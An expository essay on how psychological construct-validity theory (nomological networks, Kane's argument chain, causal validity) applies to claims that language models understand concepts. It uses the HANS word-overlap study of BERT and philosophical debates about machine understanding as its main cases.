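# Construct validity standards for claims that language models understand concepts

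## The claim and why test scores alone do not settle it

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the attribute the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because nobody can observe intelligence, anxiety or reading comprehension directly. They called such attributes constructs, which researchers have to infer from measurements. AI researchers now face the same problem when a language model does well on a test of some concept and they want to know whether the score supports saying that the model understands the concept.

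A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, gives the example that a model of English should rate "salt and pepper" as more likely than "salt and computer". Today's models are large neural networks. Engineers train them on enormous amounts of text, adjusting their internal numbers until they predict words well. A trained model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Evaluators usually score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

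Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes the phrase "near-human levels of comprehension", which claims much more than a percentage score on a test. The general claim is that a model understands concept C, based on a high score on a test of C. The rival claim is that the model matches surface patterns that go with C, which are regularities in wording, format or frequency that predict the right answer without the concept. Both claims predict the high score, so the score can't show which is correct. Psychologists know this problem from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the person asking.

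Some people reject the claim before any testing because they think text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. Trott points out that they must then conclude that any test of understanding a model passes is a bad test. Trott leans towards judging by behaviour instead, an approach that depends entirely on how good the tests are.

### The word-overlap case of 2019

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and has to decide whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pointed out that a model could get such pairs right without understanding the sentences, by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made up of its own words. That assumption gives the wrong answer when the premise is changed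 to "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

They had reason to suspect that models would take this shortcut. MNLI, the training set they used, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In 2,158 of them, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and follows from it. In only 261 others, the hypothesis also uses only words from the premise but does not follow, so a model gains very little by learning these exceptions.

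So they built a test, HANS, that includes sentence pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS also targets two narrower shortcuts, which assume that a premise implies any unbroken stretch of itself (inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced") or any complete grammatical unit inside it (inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran"). For each of the three shortcuts, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model could not use plausibility to guess the answer.

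They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. Every model scored at least 93% on the HANS examples where a shortcut gives the right answer. The table shows each model's MNLI score beside its scores on the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50% in the last three columns.

| Model | Type | MNLI test | Word overlap misleads | Unbroken stretch misleads | Grammatical unit misleads |
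|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | processes words in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | uses a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | pretrained on a large body of text | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% are more informative than scores near 50%, which a model could get by guessing. These models gave the wrong answer nearly every time, as they would if they relied on the shortcut. BERT, the strongest of them, was a partial exception. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs in which the subject and object swapped places.

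The difficulty of the questions does not seem to explain the models' mistakes. Three linguists who did not know the project averaged 97% on a sample, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it did not (77%), while nearly all the models' mistakes were in one of these two categories. BERT also seemed to have the necessary grammar, since earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the mistakes mostly to the training set, which provided little training signal for applying whatever grammar the models had to inference.

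To check this, they added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to the training data. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. Its score on the ordinary MNLI test went from 84.1% to 84.4%. In other words, the ordinary test barely registered the difference between a model that fell for the shortcuts most of the time and one that never did. (The 100% needs some care too, because HANS had by then become more of what the model had trained on. When the researchers held some sentence types back from the added data, BERT coped with several of them but got 0% on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis.)

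In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made the same point without changing the data. They trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI that differed only in random details of the training. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test questions, but between 0% and 66.2% on questions that swapped subject and object. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies that did better on misleading word overlap as using syntax, and the rest as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

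These findings are about models from 2019. They hold up for BERT, which *UNMASK* (2026) retrained in the ordinary way and found to score about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three misleading parts of HANS. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger models, including GPT-4, on HANS and on sentence-rearranging tasks, teaching them each task with a few worked examples in the prompt. Results varied widely between models, and even very large ones were prone to surface shortcuts. Those models are now old too, and only a new test could show whether a current model relies on word overlap.

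### What a score on fresh questions supports

The reasoning behind HANS still holds, and Mueller and colleagues express it in symbols. For a question $x$, let $s(x)=1$ if the intended rule gives the right answer, and $p(x)=1$ if the surface pattern does. Every question in both of their test sets has $s(x)=1$, but $p(x)=1$ throughout the ordinary set and $p(x)=0$ throughout the diagnostic set. A model that relies on the pattern alone scores 100% on the ordinary set and 0% on the diagnostic set, while a model that uses the intended rule scores 100% on both. Adding more ordinary questions therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

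Real benchmarks contain some exceptions to the pattern. If the pattern fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, a model that relies on it entirely scores $1-\varepsilon$. In MNLI's training data, 261 pairs are exceptions to the overlap shortcut, or about one in 1,500. On a test set with the same mix, getting every exception wrong would lower a model's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

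Pairs with complete word overlap make up less than 1% of the training data, so the strict form of the shortcut cannot explain BERT's 84% score. McCoy and colleagues established that the score was compatible with a wrong rule, but they suggest only that invalid shortcuts may explain the high scores.

A good score on fresh questions still rules out the simplest worry, that the model had memorised the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme for this purpose which, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, keeps the test data away from models beforehand. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. With enough fresh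 questions and properly calculated error bars, an evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy. For models that learn from labelled examples, as BERT did here, *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) calls error on held-out test data a reliable proxy for error over the whole population.

The questions in a test are a sample from a population of similar questions, which statisticians call the distribution. Inferring that a model understands the concept requires a further premise, that a model could succeed on such questions only by understanding it. Sampling more of these questions does not support that premise, which was false in the MNLI case. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the related argument that scoring by mean success alone gives the same score to systems that behave quite differently, and cannot predict how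 they will do when the mix of difficulty changes.

MNLI is still a useful test for some purposes. Someone who needs to sort pairs like those in MNLI can use the 84% as a measure of how well BERT does that task. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on how the score is interpreted. In 2019, there was good evidence that BERT gets about 84% of pairs like these right, but not that it understands when one sentence follows from another.

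### Reliability, validity and two kinds of evidence

Psychologists disagree about what validity is, but they share a basic vocabulary for the ways a measurement can go wrong. The first term is reliability, which *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines as the extent to which scores stay consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. Asking a language model the same question again is one such replication. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether logical statements are valid. The models' answers to any single question were more consistent on the table task.

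A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong. The 100 copies of BERT are a similar case, though their scores were consistent across retrained models rather than across repeated tests of one model.

The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) names two main threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. MNLI, for example, included almost no sentence pairs with matching words but different meanings. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. A mathematics test written in difficult English partly measures English. In natural language inference, McCoy and colleagues mention that a model might answer "contradiction" whenever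 the word "not" appears, because "not" is so common in the contradictory pairs of standard training sets. If one model learns this shortcut and another does not, their scores will differ for a reason that has little to do with inference. The two threats tend to occur together, since a shortcut raises scores most when the test lacks the questions that would expose it.

To rule such things out, researchers compare a test with other measures. Suppose a psychologist writes a questionnaire for anxiety and gives it to a group of people, along with a questionnaire for depression. If people who score high on the anxiety questionnaire also get high anxiety ratings from a clinician who interviews them, the psychologist has convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Some correlation between the two questionnaires is normal, because anxious people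 are often depressed too. But if the anxiety questionnaire correlates as strongly with the depression questionnaire as with the clinician's anxiety ratings, it may be measuring general distress, or just a tendency to choose high ratings. The psychologist would then lack discriminant evidence, which is evidence that a measure separates its construct from others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI benchmarks, asks whether results correlate with, and only with, tests of similar phenomena.

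*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct in this sense, with mathematics as the example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. They should also be distinguishable from scores on tests of other capabilities, because a model that is good at everything will do well on a mathematics test whatever the test measures. Adding more benchmarks does not by itself meet this second requirement. Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, grants that success on very many tests looks like convergent evidence, but objects that the field has made little effort to specify the construct on which the tests should converge.

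Natural language inference had two tests meant to measure the same construct, MNLI and HANS. The scores of 100 copies of BERT differed by at most about one percentage point on MNLI, but by as much as 66 points on the subject-object swaps in HANS.

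## Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists have three main accounts of validity, and each requires different evidence to show that a model understands a concept. To compare them, suppose an evaluator writes 200 questions about opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by making a choice. For an evening at the cinema, that might be the wages from a shift at work. A language model answers 180 of the questions correctly, and the evaluator concludes that it understands the concept.

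### Validity as fit with a network of laws

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard, as when an employer compares applicants' test scores with how well they later do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote about attributes that have no such standard. No later event can show for certain how anxious a person was, and no list of tasks covers everything people mean by anxiety. Understanding opportunity cost has no such standard either.

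They proposed that researchers say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. A law may connect two observable things, a construct with something observable, or two constructs, and it may hold always or only with some probability. Some of the laws must lead to observations, or nobody could test the network. To validate a test, a researcher assumes that it measures the construct, works out what the network predicts about the scores, and checks those predictions against data.

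Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their imagined follow-up results, the test correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. They think the near-zero correlations make it fairly safe to reject ambition as the explanation.

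They did not believe a single number could usually express construct validity, though data can sometimes set limits on how much of the variance in test scores the construct accounts for. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common, so at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, then $0.60^2 = 36\%$ is a tentative lower limit on the share that does. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variance.

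For the opportunity cost test, the evaluator would have to write down a network. It might include the predictions that a model which understands the concept can find the cost even when the question never mentions the alternative given up, and that it does equally well whether or not the words "opportunity cost" appear. The 90% score then supports the claim only as one successful prediction among several.

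Experiments that change the test-taker also provide evidence about a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores on it but does not improve their schoolwork. BERT's perfect score on HANS after extra training can be doubted for a similar reason.

A network can settle a dispute only between people who accept it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly assaulting others and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness could convince the first that it does not. This problem is severe for "understanding". Suppose one researcher thinks that understanding opportunity cost means using the idea correctly in many situations, while another thinks it also takes experience of making choices.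 The first can learn a lot from further tests, but none of them will change the second's mind. More data cannot resolve their disagreement until each says which network they have in mind.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even psychologists rarely test their measures against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

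### Validity as a well-supported argument

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restated an account from 1989 that covers much more than the network. It defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support people's interpretations of scores and the actions they base on them. Validity is a property of the scores' meaning, not of the test itself, because scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting. The same questions could therefore support a conclusion about economics students but not about a language model. Validity also comes in degrees, as Messick emphasised in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), and new findings can raise or lower it.

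Messick warned that some people find a test easy for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can include clues in the format or prior knowledge of the material. A reading test, for example, will overrate someone who already knows the passage well. This warning fits language models closely because a model's training text may contain the economics textbooks from which an evaluator draws questions.

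Kane (2013) turned this kind of judgment into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The evaluator writes out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then judges how plausible they are. Kane describes four kinds of inference: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a school wants to use the model as an economics tutor because of its result on the opportunity cost test.

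In scoring, the evaluator converts the model's answers into the figure of 180 out of 200. This assumes that the answer key is right and that the marking gives credit for correct answers and nothing else. A program that marks by looking for the right number may accept one that the model reached by bad reasoning, or reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

In the generalization step, the evaluator infers from a score of 90% on these questions that the model would score about 90% on questions of the same kind. If the 200 questions are a random sample, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. An evaluator who wrote 20 questions and made ten versions of each by changing the names and prices has much less information than 200 independent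 questions would provide.

Extrapolation is the step from questions of that kind to the other situations in which the concept applies, such as a student's muddled question about whether to take a summer job or a news story about a city that builds a stadium on land it already owns. The conclusion that the model understands opportunity cost depends on this step, so the evaluator needs evidence from such situations. In the MNLI case, the argument failed at this step.

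The decision step goes from the conclusion about the model to letting it teach. Even if the model understands opportunity cost, a tutor also has to notice what a student has misunderstood, and the school needs some evidence that students learn more with the tutor than without it. Messick would consider the results of using the model when judging validity. If the tutor confuses its students, the school should find out whether the test left out something important. The test may have been accurate and the school wrong to use its result this way.

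Evidence for one of these inferences is not evidence for the others. Kane considers an interpretation invalid if it is poorly defined or depends on doubtful inferences, so an evaluator with limited evidence has good reason to claim less. Claiming that the model correctly answers about 90% of textbook questions on opportunity cost requires only scoring and generalization. If the evaluator claims that it understands the concept, extrapolation is needed too, and somebody has to decide how far to extrapolate.

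### Validity as causation

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A test can meet these conditions without anyone knowing that it does. Borsboom and his colleagues thought that validity theorists had confused validity with validation, which is the collection of evidence about whether a test is valid.

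On this view, correlations cannot make a test valid, because they have no direction. Borsboom and colleagues point out that height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, yet a bathroom scale does not measure height. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough. Thunder and lightning occur together because one electrical discharge produces both, but detecting thunder is not the same as detecting lightning.

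They also think the networks psychologists actually have are too loose to identify a construct. If a network describes intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit, including a good education. An evaluator who describes an understanding of opportunity cost as whatever makes a model good at economics questions has the same problem, because skill at imitating economics textbooks also fits.

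The causal standard requires the evaluator to show that something in the model amounts to understanding opportunity cost and that the model would have scored worse without it. The test would not meet this standard if the model had memorised the answers, however well its scores agreed with its scores on other economics tests.

On the causal account, calling an intelligence test valid means that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, not that one person's intelligence caused that person's score. But the evaluator's claim is about a single model, so the evaluator needs something to compare that model with. This could be other models, or copies of the same model with some part of their internal workings changed.

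Borsboom and colleagues want validation to focus on the processes that connect the attribute with the score. Messick also thought that directly studying the processes behind test answers might provide the most illuminating evidence. So people who disagree about what makes a test valid may still recommend the same experiment.

### Freiesleben's argument for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts and argues that the network account currently suits language models best. Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. A defender of the causal account could respond that nobody should talk about models' capabilities until someone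 finds such an attribute. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead define a capability as a pattern of behaviour. But a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another, so this definition leaves a set of associations, much as in the network account.

Freiesleben argues that Messick and Kane's approach gives little help in defining the construct. Kane's chain requires the evaluator to justify the step from textbook questions to understanding, but it does not include a theory of understanding. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Some writers therefore treat the accounts as complementary. They use a network to give the construct its meaning, an argument to connect it with practical uses, and a causal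 interpretation where the evidence allows one. This seems right for claims about concepts, since an evaluator who writes out Kane's chain may still need a network to fill in the extrapolation step.

Freiesleben sets out a four-step procedure, using reasoning as the example. The researcher first defines a network, which Freiesleben takes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom level, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top that explains why people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. Reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Freiesleben's network predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence.

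The researcher then builds a test for each task. A test of sequence continuation might ask what follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The researcher checks that the questions represent the task and that the models did not see them in training. Two separately built tests of the same task should give similar results. If people will use the score to choose a model for a real job, such as filling in tax forms, the score should also predict how well models do that job.

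The researcher then combines the task scores into an ability score, $R = \sum_i w_i t_i$, where $t_i$ is a model's score on task $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that task in the network. With scores for every model on a leaderboard, the researcher can check whether reasoning correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence, as the network predicts. If the results conflict with the network, the researcher changes the tests or the network and repeats the procedure. Once the results fit, the researcher can say that the benchmark measures reasoning *relative to that network*.

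Borsboom's objection that correlations are never enough applies to this procedure. Freiesleben replies that if causal structures underlie the scores, they will produce systematic correlations, so a good fit is at least a necessary condition. If no such structures exist, a good fit still partially justifies describing models in terms from human psychology.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the objection. General ability alone could produce the predicted correlation between reasoning and working memory. A correlation also isn't strictly necessary. Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of one construct can have a low correlation if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. If every model on the leaderboard has the same level of ability, there is no variation to correlate, even if the test measures that ability perfectly.

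The procedure also provides too little evidence about individual models. Correlations across a leaderboard can show that a benchmark usually ranks models sensibly, but one of those models may still have got its score by memorising the questions. An evaluator who wants to say that a particular model understands opportunity cost needs evidence about that model.

Another objection is that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, may supply the causes that the causal account needs. Freiesleben considers its results too fragmentary so far. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but not robust ones for reasoning in general. This reply is stronger for reasoning than for single concepts. Opportunity cost is much closer in scale to addition than to reasoning, so researchers might find its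 mechanism long before they find one for reasoning. They would still have to show that the mechanism produces the right answers across the situations where the concept applies.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities are organised in people, and they may be organised differently in models. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ. The reasons for starting with a human theory are that it is mature and well supported, and that it keeps words close to their ordinary meanings. People who hear that a model is good at reasoning will expect it to have the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning in a person.

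The human theory is of limited use for single concepts because it deals with abilities that each cover many concepts. An evaluator testing for opportunity cost would have to write most of the network from scratch. Freiesleben expects rich networks to be easier to test in models than in people, since researchers can run a model on as many benchmarks as they like, whereas human volunteers get tired. The evaluator would still have to come up with the predictions to test.

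### When the data contradict the network

Freiesleben's last step, resolving conflicts, runs into a difficulty named after the philosophers Pierre Duhem and Willard Van Orman Quine. A prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis is wrong. In construct validation, let $T$ be the claim that the test measures the construct, $N$ the claim that the network is correct, and $D$ the claim that the study was properly designed. Together they imply a prediction $P$:

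$$(T \land N \land D) \Rightarrow P$$

If $P$ is false, at least one of $T$, $N$ and $D$ is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Cronbach and Meehl list the same three possibilities for a researcher whose data contradict a prediction.

Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning tests and very low on working memory tests, which the human theory would not predict. Models may be able to pass the reasoning test too easily without reasoning. The working memory test may be hard for models for reasons unrelated to memory. Or models may reason in a way that depends less on working memory than human reasoning does.

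Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. Cronbach and Meehl would have the researcher decide from earlier evidence, doubting the test if the theory has a long record of success and the theory if the test does. They thought most cases in psychology fell somewhere in between. For language models, neither has much of a record, since the benchmarks are new and the theory is about people. Suspecting the benchmark first is sensible, but it could be wrong in any given case.

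Further evidence can make some of the explanations less likely. For example, BERT's low scores on HANS might have meant that the test was unfair, but the human results counted against that. The causal account faces the same difficulty, because a researcher who changes a model's internal state and sees no effect on its answers may have changed the wrong thing.

A researcher can legitimately change the network to accommodate a failed prediction, but Cronbach and Meehl say that doing so in effect redefines the construct, and that the researcher then has to test the new version on fresh data. Suppose the model in the opportunity cost example fails whenever a question leaves out the alternative that someone gave up. The evaluator could decide that understanding the concept does not require finding unstated alternatives. The model would then still count as understanding opportunity cost, but in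 a weaker sense than a teacher would have in mind, and the evaluator would have to say so.

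## What understanding a concept would predict

Most claims that a model understands something don't include a definition of understanding, and an evaluator can't acknowledge changing a definition that nobody wrote down. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, shows why the definition matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and answers 83% of test questions correctly. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and answers 76% correctly. Two people can agree on every fact about these programs and still disagree about which one understands falling objects better. Someone who thinks understanding consists of test performance should choose LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding can choose EQUATION, because its formula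 captures how distance depends on time.

If the test also included times that aren't in the table, LOOK-UP would fail on them and EQUATION would not. Someone who equates understanding with performance could then prefer EQUATION too, but only because it answered the new questions correctly.

### What a model can do with a concept

The simplest proposal is that having a concept means correctly sorting things that fall under it from things that don't. The potemkin framework, a formal account of models that pass a test of a concept and then fail to use it, treats concepts as functions that classify cases. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) includes a test of correct labelling, which a model passes however it arrives at its labels. The sorting view predicts that a model's label for a picture changes when a triangle in it becomes a square, and stays the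 same when only the background changes. It predicts nothing about other uses of the concept, so a model could sort shapes perfectly and still be unable to draw a triangle or say what follows from something being one. Perfect sorting may also be too strict a requirement. Lovering and Pavlick point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts. For example, no list of physical features determines what counts as a postage stamp, because stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they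 could buy stamps with them. On this view, a change to one concept should carry over to connected concepts without separate teaching, which the sorting view does not predict.

Millière and Buckner (2026) list several difficulties with this view in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. If every relation contributes to a concept's meaning, a change anywhere in the network could change every meaning in it. It is also unclear whether the correlations a model learns by predicting words amount to the right relations or merely simulate them. An evaluator can address the first difficulty by specifying in advance which relations matter for the concept. The second is harder to address because a model that simulates the relations well enough would give the same answers as one that has them.

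Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe concepts as mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. People use these mental models to make predictions and analogies, work out what would have happened otherwise, test ideas by intervening in the world, and explain things to others. The mental models are also compact and need little data. If a language model understands a concept in this sense, it should be able to answer questions about changed circumstances, such as what would happen to the post if nobody checked stamps any more. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the language models of 2022 showed only limited signs of these abilities. That judgement is now old, but their list of abilities still works as a set of predictions. They also asked whether a vast system of correlations might produce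 equivalent abilities, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations shortcuts.

### What has to be inside the model

Some definitions also set requirements for a model's internal workings. Lovering and Pavlick quote five conditions that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for concepts in 1998. Concepts must act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, and combine into thoughts and more complex concepts whose content comes from their parts. Many concepts must be learned, and different people must be able to share the same concept.

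The condition about combination predicts that related abilities occur together. In Millière and Buckner's example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The condition about causes predicts that if a system builds its concept of ice from "water" and "solid", removing "solid" from its internal state will leave "water" intact and change what the system does with ice. Testing this requires intervening on the internal state, because no list of answers can confirm it. Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions into tests of this kind for neural networks.

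In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding by a model's internal structure. A model with conceptual understanding has a single internal feature that unites many descriptions of the same thing. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to the bridge in any language, respond at full strength only to that bridge, and affect what the model writes. A model with what they call state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. A model with principled understanding has a compact mechanism that produces many facts, so it no longer has to store them one by one.

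Their account predicts that a model will often have both good and crude mechanisms. It might apply a principle to one question and a memorised association to the next. If so, an evaluator can't say in general whether the model understands a concept, and has to specify the tasks on which it does.

### Views that no test could satisfy

In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because nothing connects its words to the world. Piantadosi and Hill retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus may use "coconut" correctly in conversation, but it could not pick out a coconut. The argument's distinctive prediction is that anyone who understands a word for a physical thing can pick out that thing. According to Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*,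 Bender and Koller accept that a model could get some meaning from images linked to words, so their argument does not directly cover the many current models that also learn from images.

No written test could change their conclusion about a model trained only on text, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reply that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. Models that learn from the community's writing may gain the ability to refer to things in much the same way. On some theories, referring requires intending to use a name as others do, and critics of this reply doubt that a model can have that intention.

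John Searle's Chinese Room is an older argument against judging understanding by behaviour. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle says nobody in the room understands Chinese, however good the answers are. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, object that nobody outside could tell if a Chinese speaker took the person's place, and that the argument lacks an explanation of what real understanding is.

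On other views, understanding requires the right history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different, very similar Alex would have left it in the same internal state. If it understands only the Alex it has met, that depends on a fact no one could discover from its answers or its internal workings. Others think that some kinds of understanding require experience, for example of love or grief, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

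These positions are common among researchers. In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that some model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. No behavioural study will persuade all of them, so evaluators who claim that a model understands should say which of these views they are setting aside. Behavioural studies can help test Fodor's conditions and Beckmann and Queloz's levels, however, because a model's answers can provide at least indirect evidence about what is inside it.

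### Capability and usefulness

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin avoid some of these disputes by asking about capabilities. In their example, a man called Kevin reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries but might still lack the ability to detect forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases or been lucky, or he may be picking out the ones in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries.

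They propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. In their definition, a model $M$ can do task $\phi$ if there are some conditions $B$, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which the following holds reliably across questions:

$$M \text{ tries to do } \phi \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ succeeds at } \phi$$

"Trying" means only that doing $\phi$ is the best explanation of the model's output. An evaluator can check this by changing the question in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that should not. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model following an earlier instruction to always answer 57 would fail the first check.

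This account predicts that a model can fail badly with one prompt and still have the capability, because another prompt may bring it out. The evaluator also discards answers where the model was not trying, which could be used to excuse failures. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by having evaluators fix the test for trying in advance and trust a result less if the model rarely tried. They accept that no behavioural check can distinguish two capabilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. They think genuine understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair.

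Van Dijk and colleagues take a pragmatic view, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When someone runs towards a bus stop, people assume that the runner wants to catch the bus because this helps them predict what the runner will do next, and they don't need to see the desire itself. Similarly, saying that a model understands something is justified if it helps people predict the model's behaviour and get things done. By this standard, the HANS results count against BERT, since assuming that it looks for word overlap predicted its answers there far better than assuming that it knows when one sentence follows from another. Van Dijk and colleagues add that scientists may have reason to require more than everyday usefulness, such as a good fit with other accepted theories.

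### The burden of proof

Some people think doubters hold models to a standard they would never apply to a person. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, compares their arguments with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Wheatley before they would vouch that she had written the poems, a test that white poets did not have to pass. Thomas Jefferson later dismissed her work as imitation. Gilestro says the moral situations are not comparable, but that the critics argue in the same way. They accept that the performance is good, call it mimicry, and don't say what would change their minds. Gilestro also complains that critics hold a model's exposure to its training text against it, although nobody discounts human experts' knowledge because it came from books. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that people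 also make many reasoning errors, and nobody concludes from this that humans cannot think.

Moore argues that when people talk to each other, they assume the other person represents things much as they do. This assumption was safe until recently, because people had never met anything non-human that could hold a conversation, but it isn't safe with a language model. Mitchell and Krakauer add that models have an enormous capacity to learn correlations, so a test that gives good evidence of understanding in people may not do so in models.

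This answer seems right as far as it goes, but people don't entirely escape the burden. Psychologists check their tests on people before relying on them, and a student who saw the exam paper beforehand gets little credit for a perfect mark. Researchers have already done much of this work for people, but only some of it for models. In both cases, it is fair to ask what else could have produced the score and whether anyone has ruled it out.

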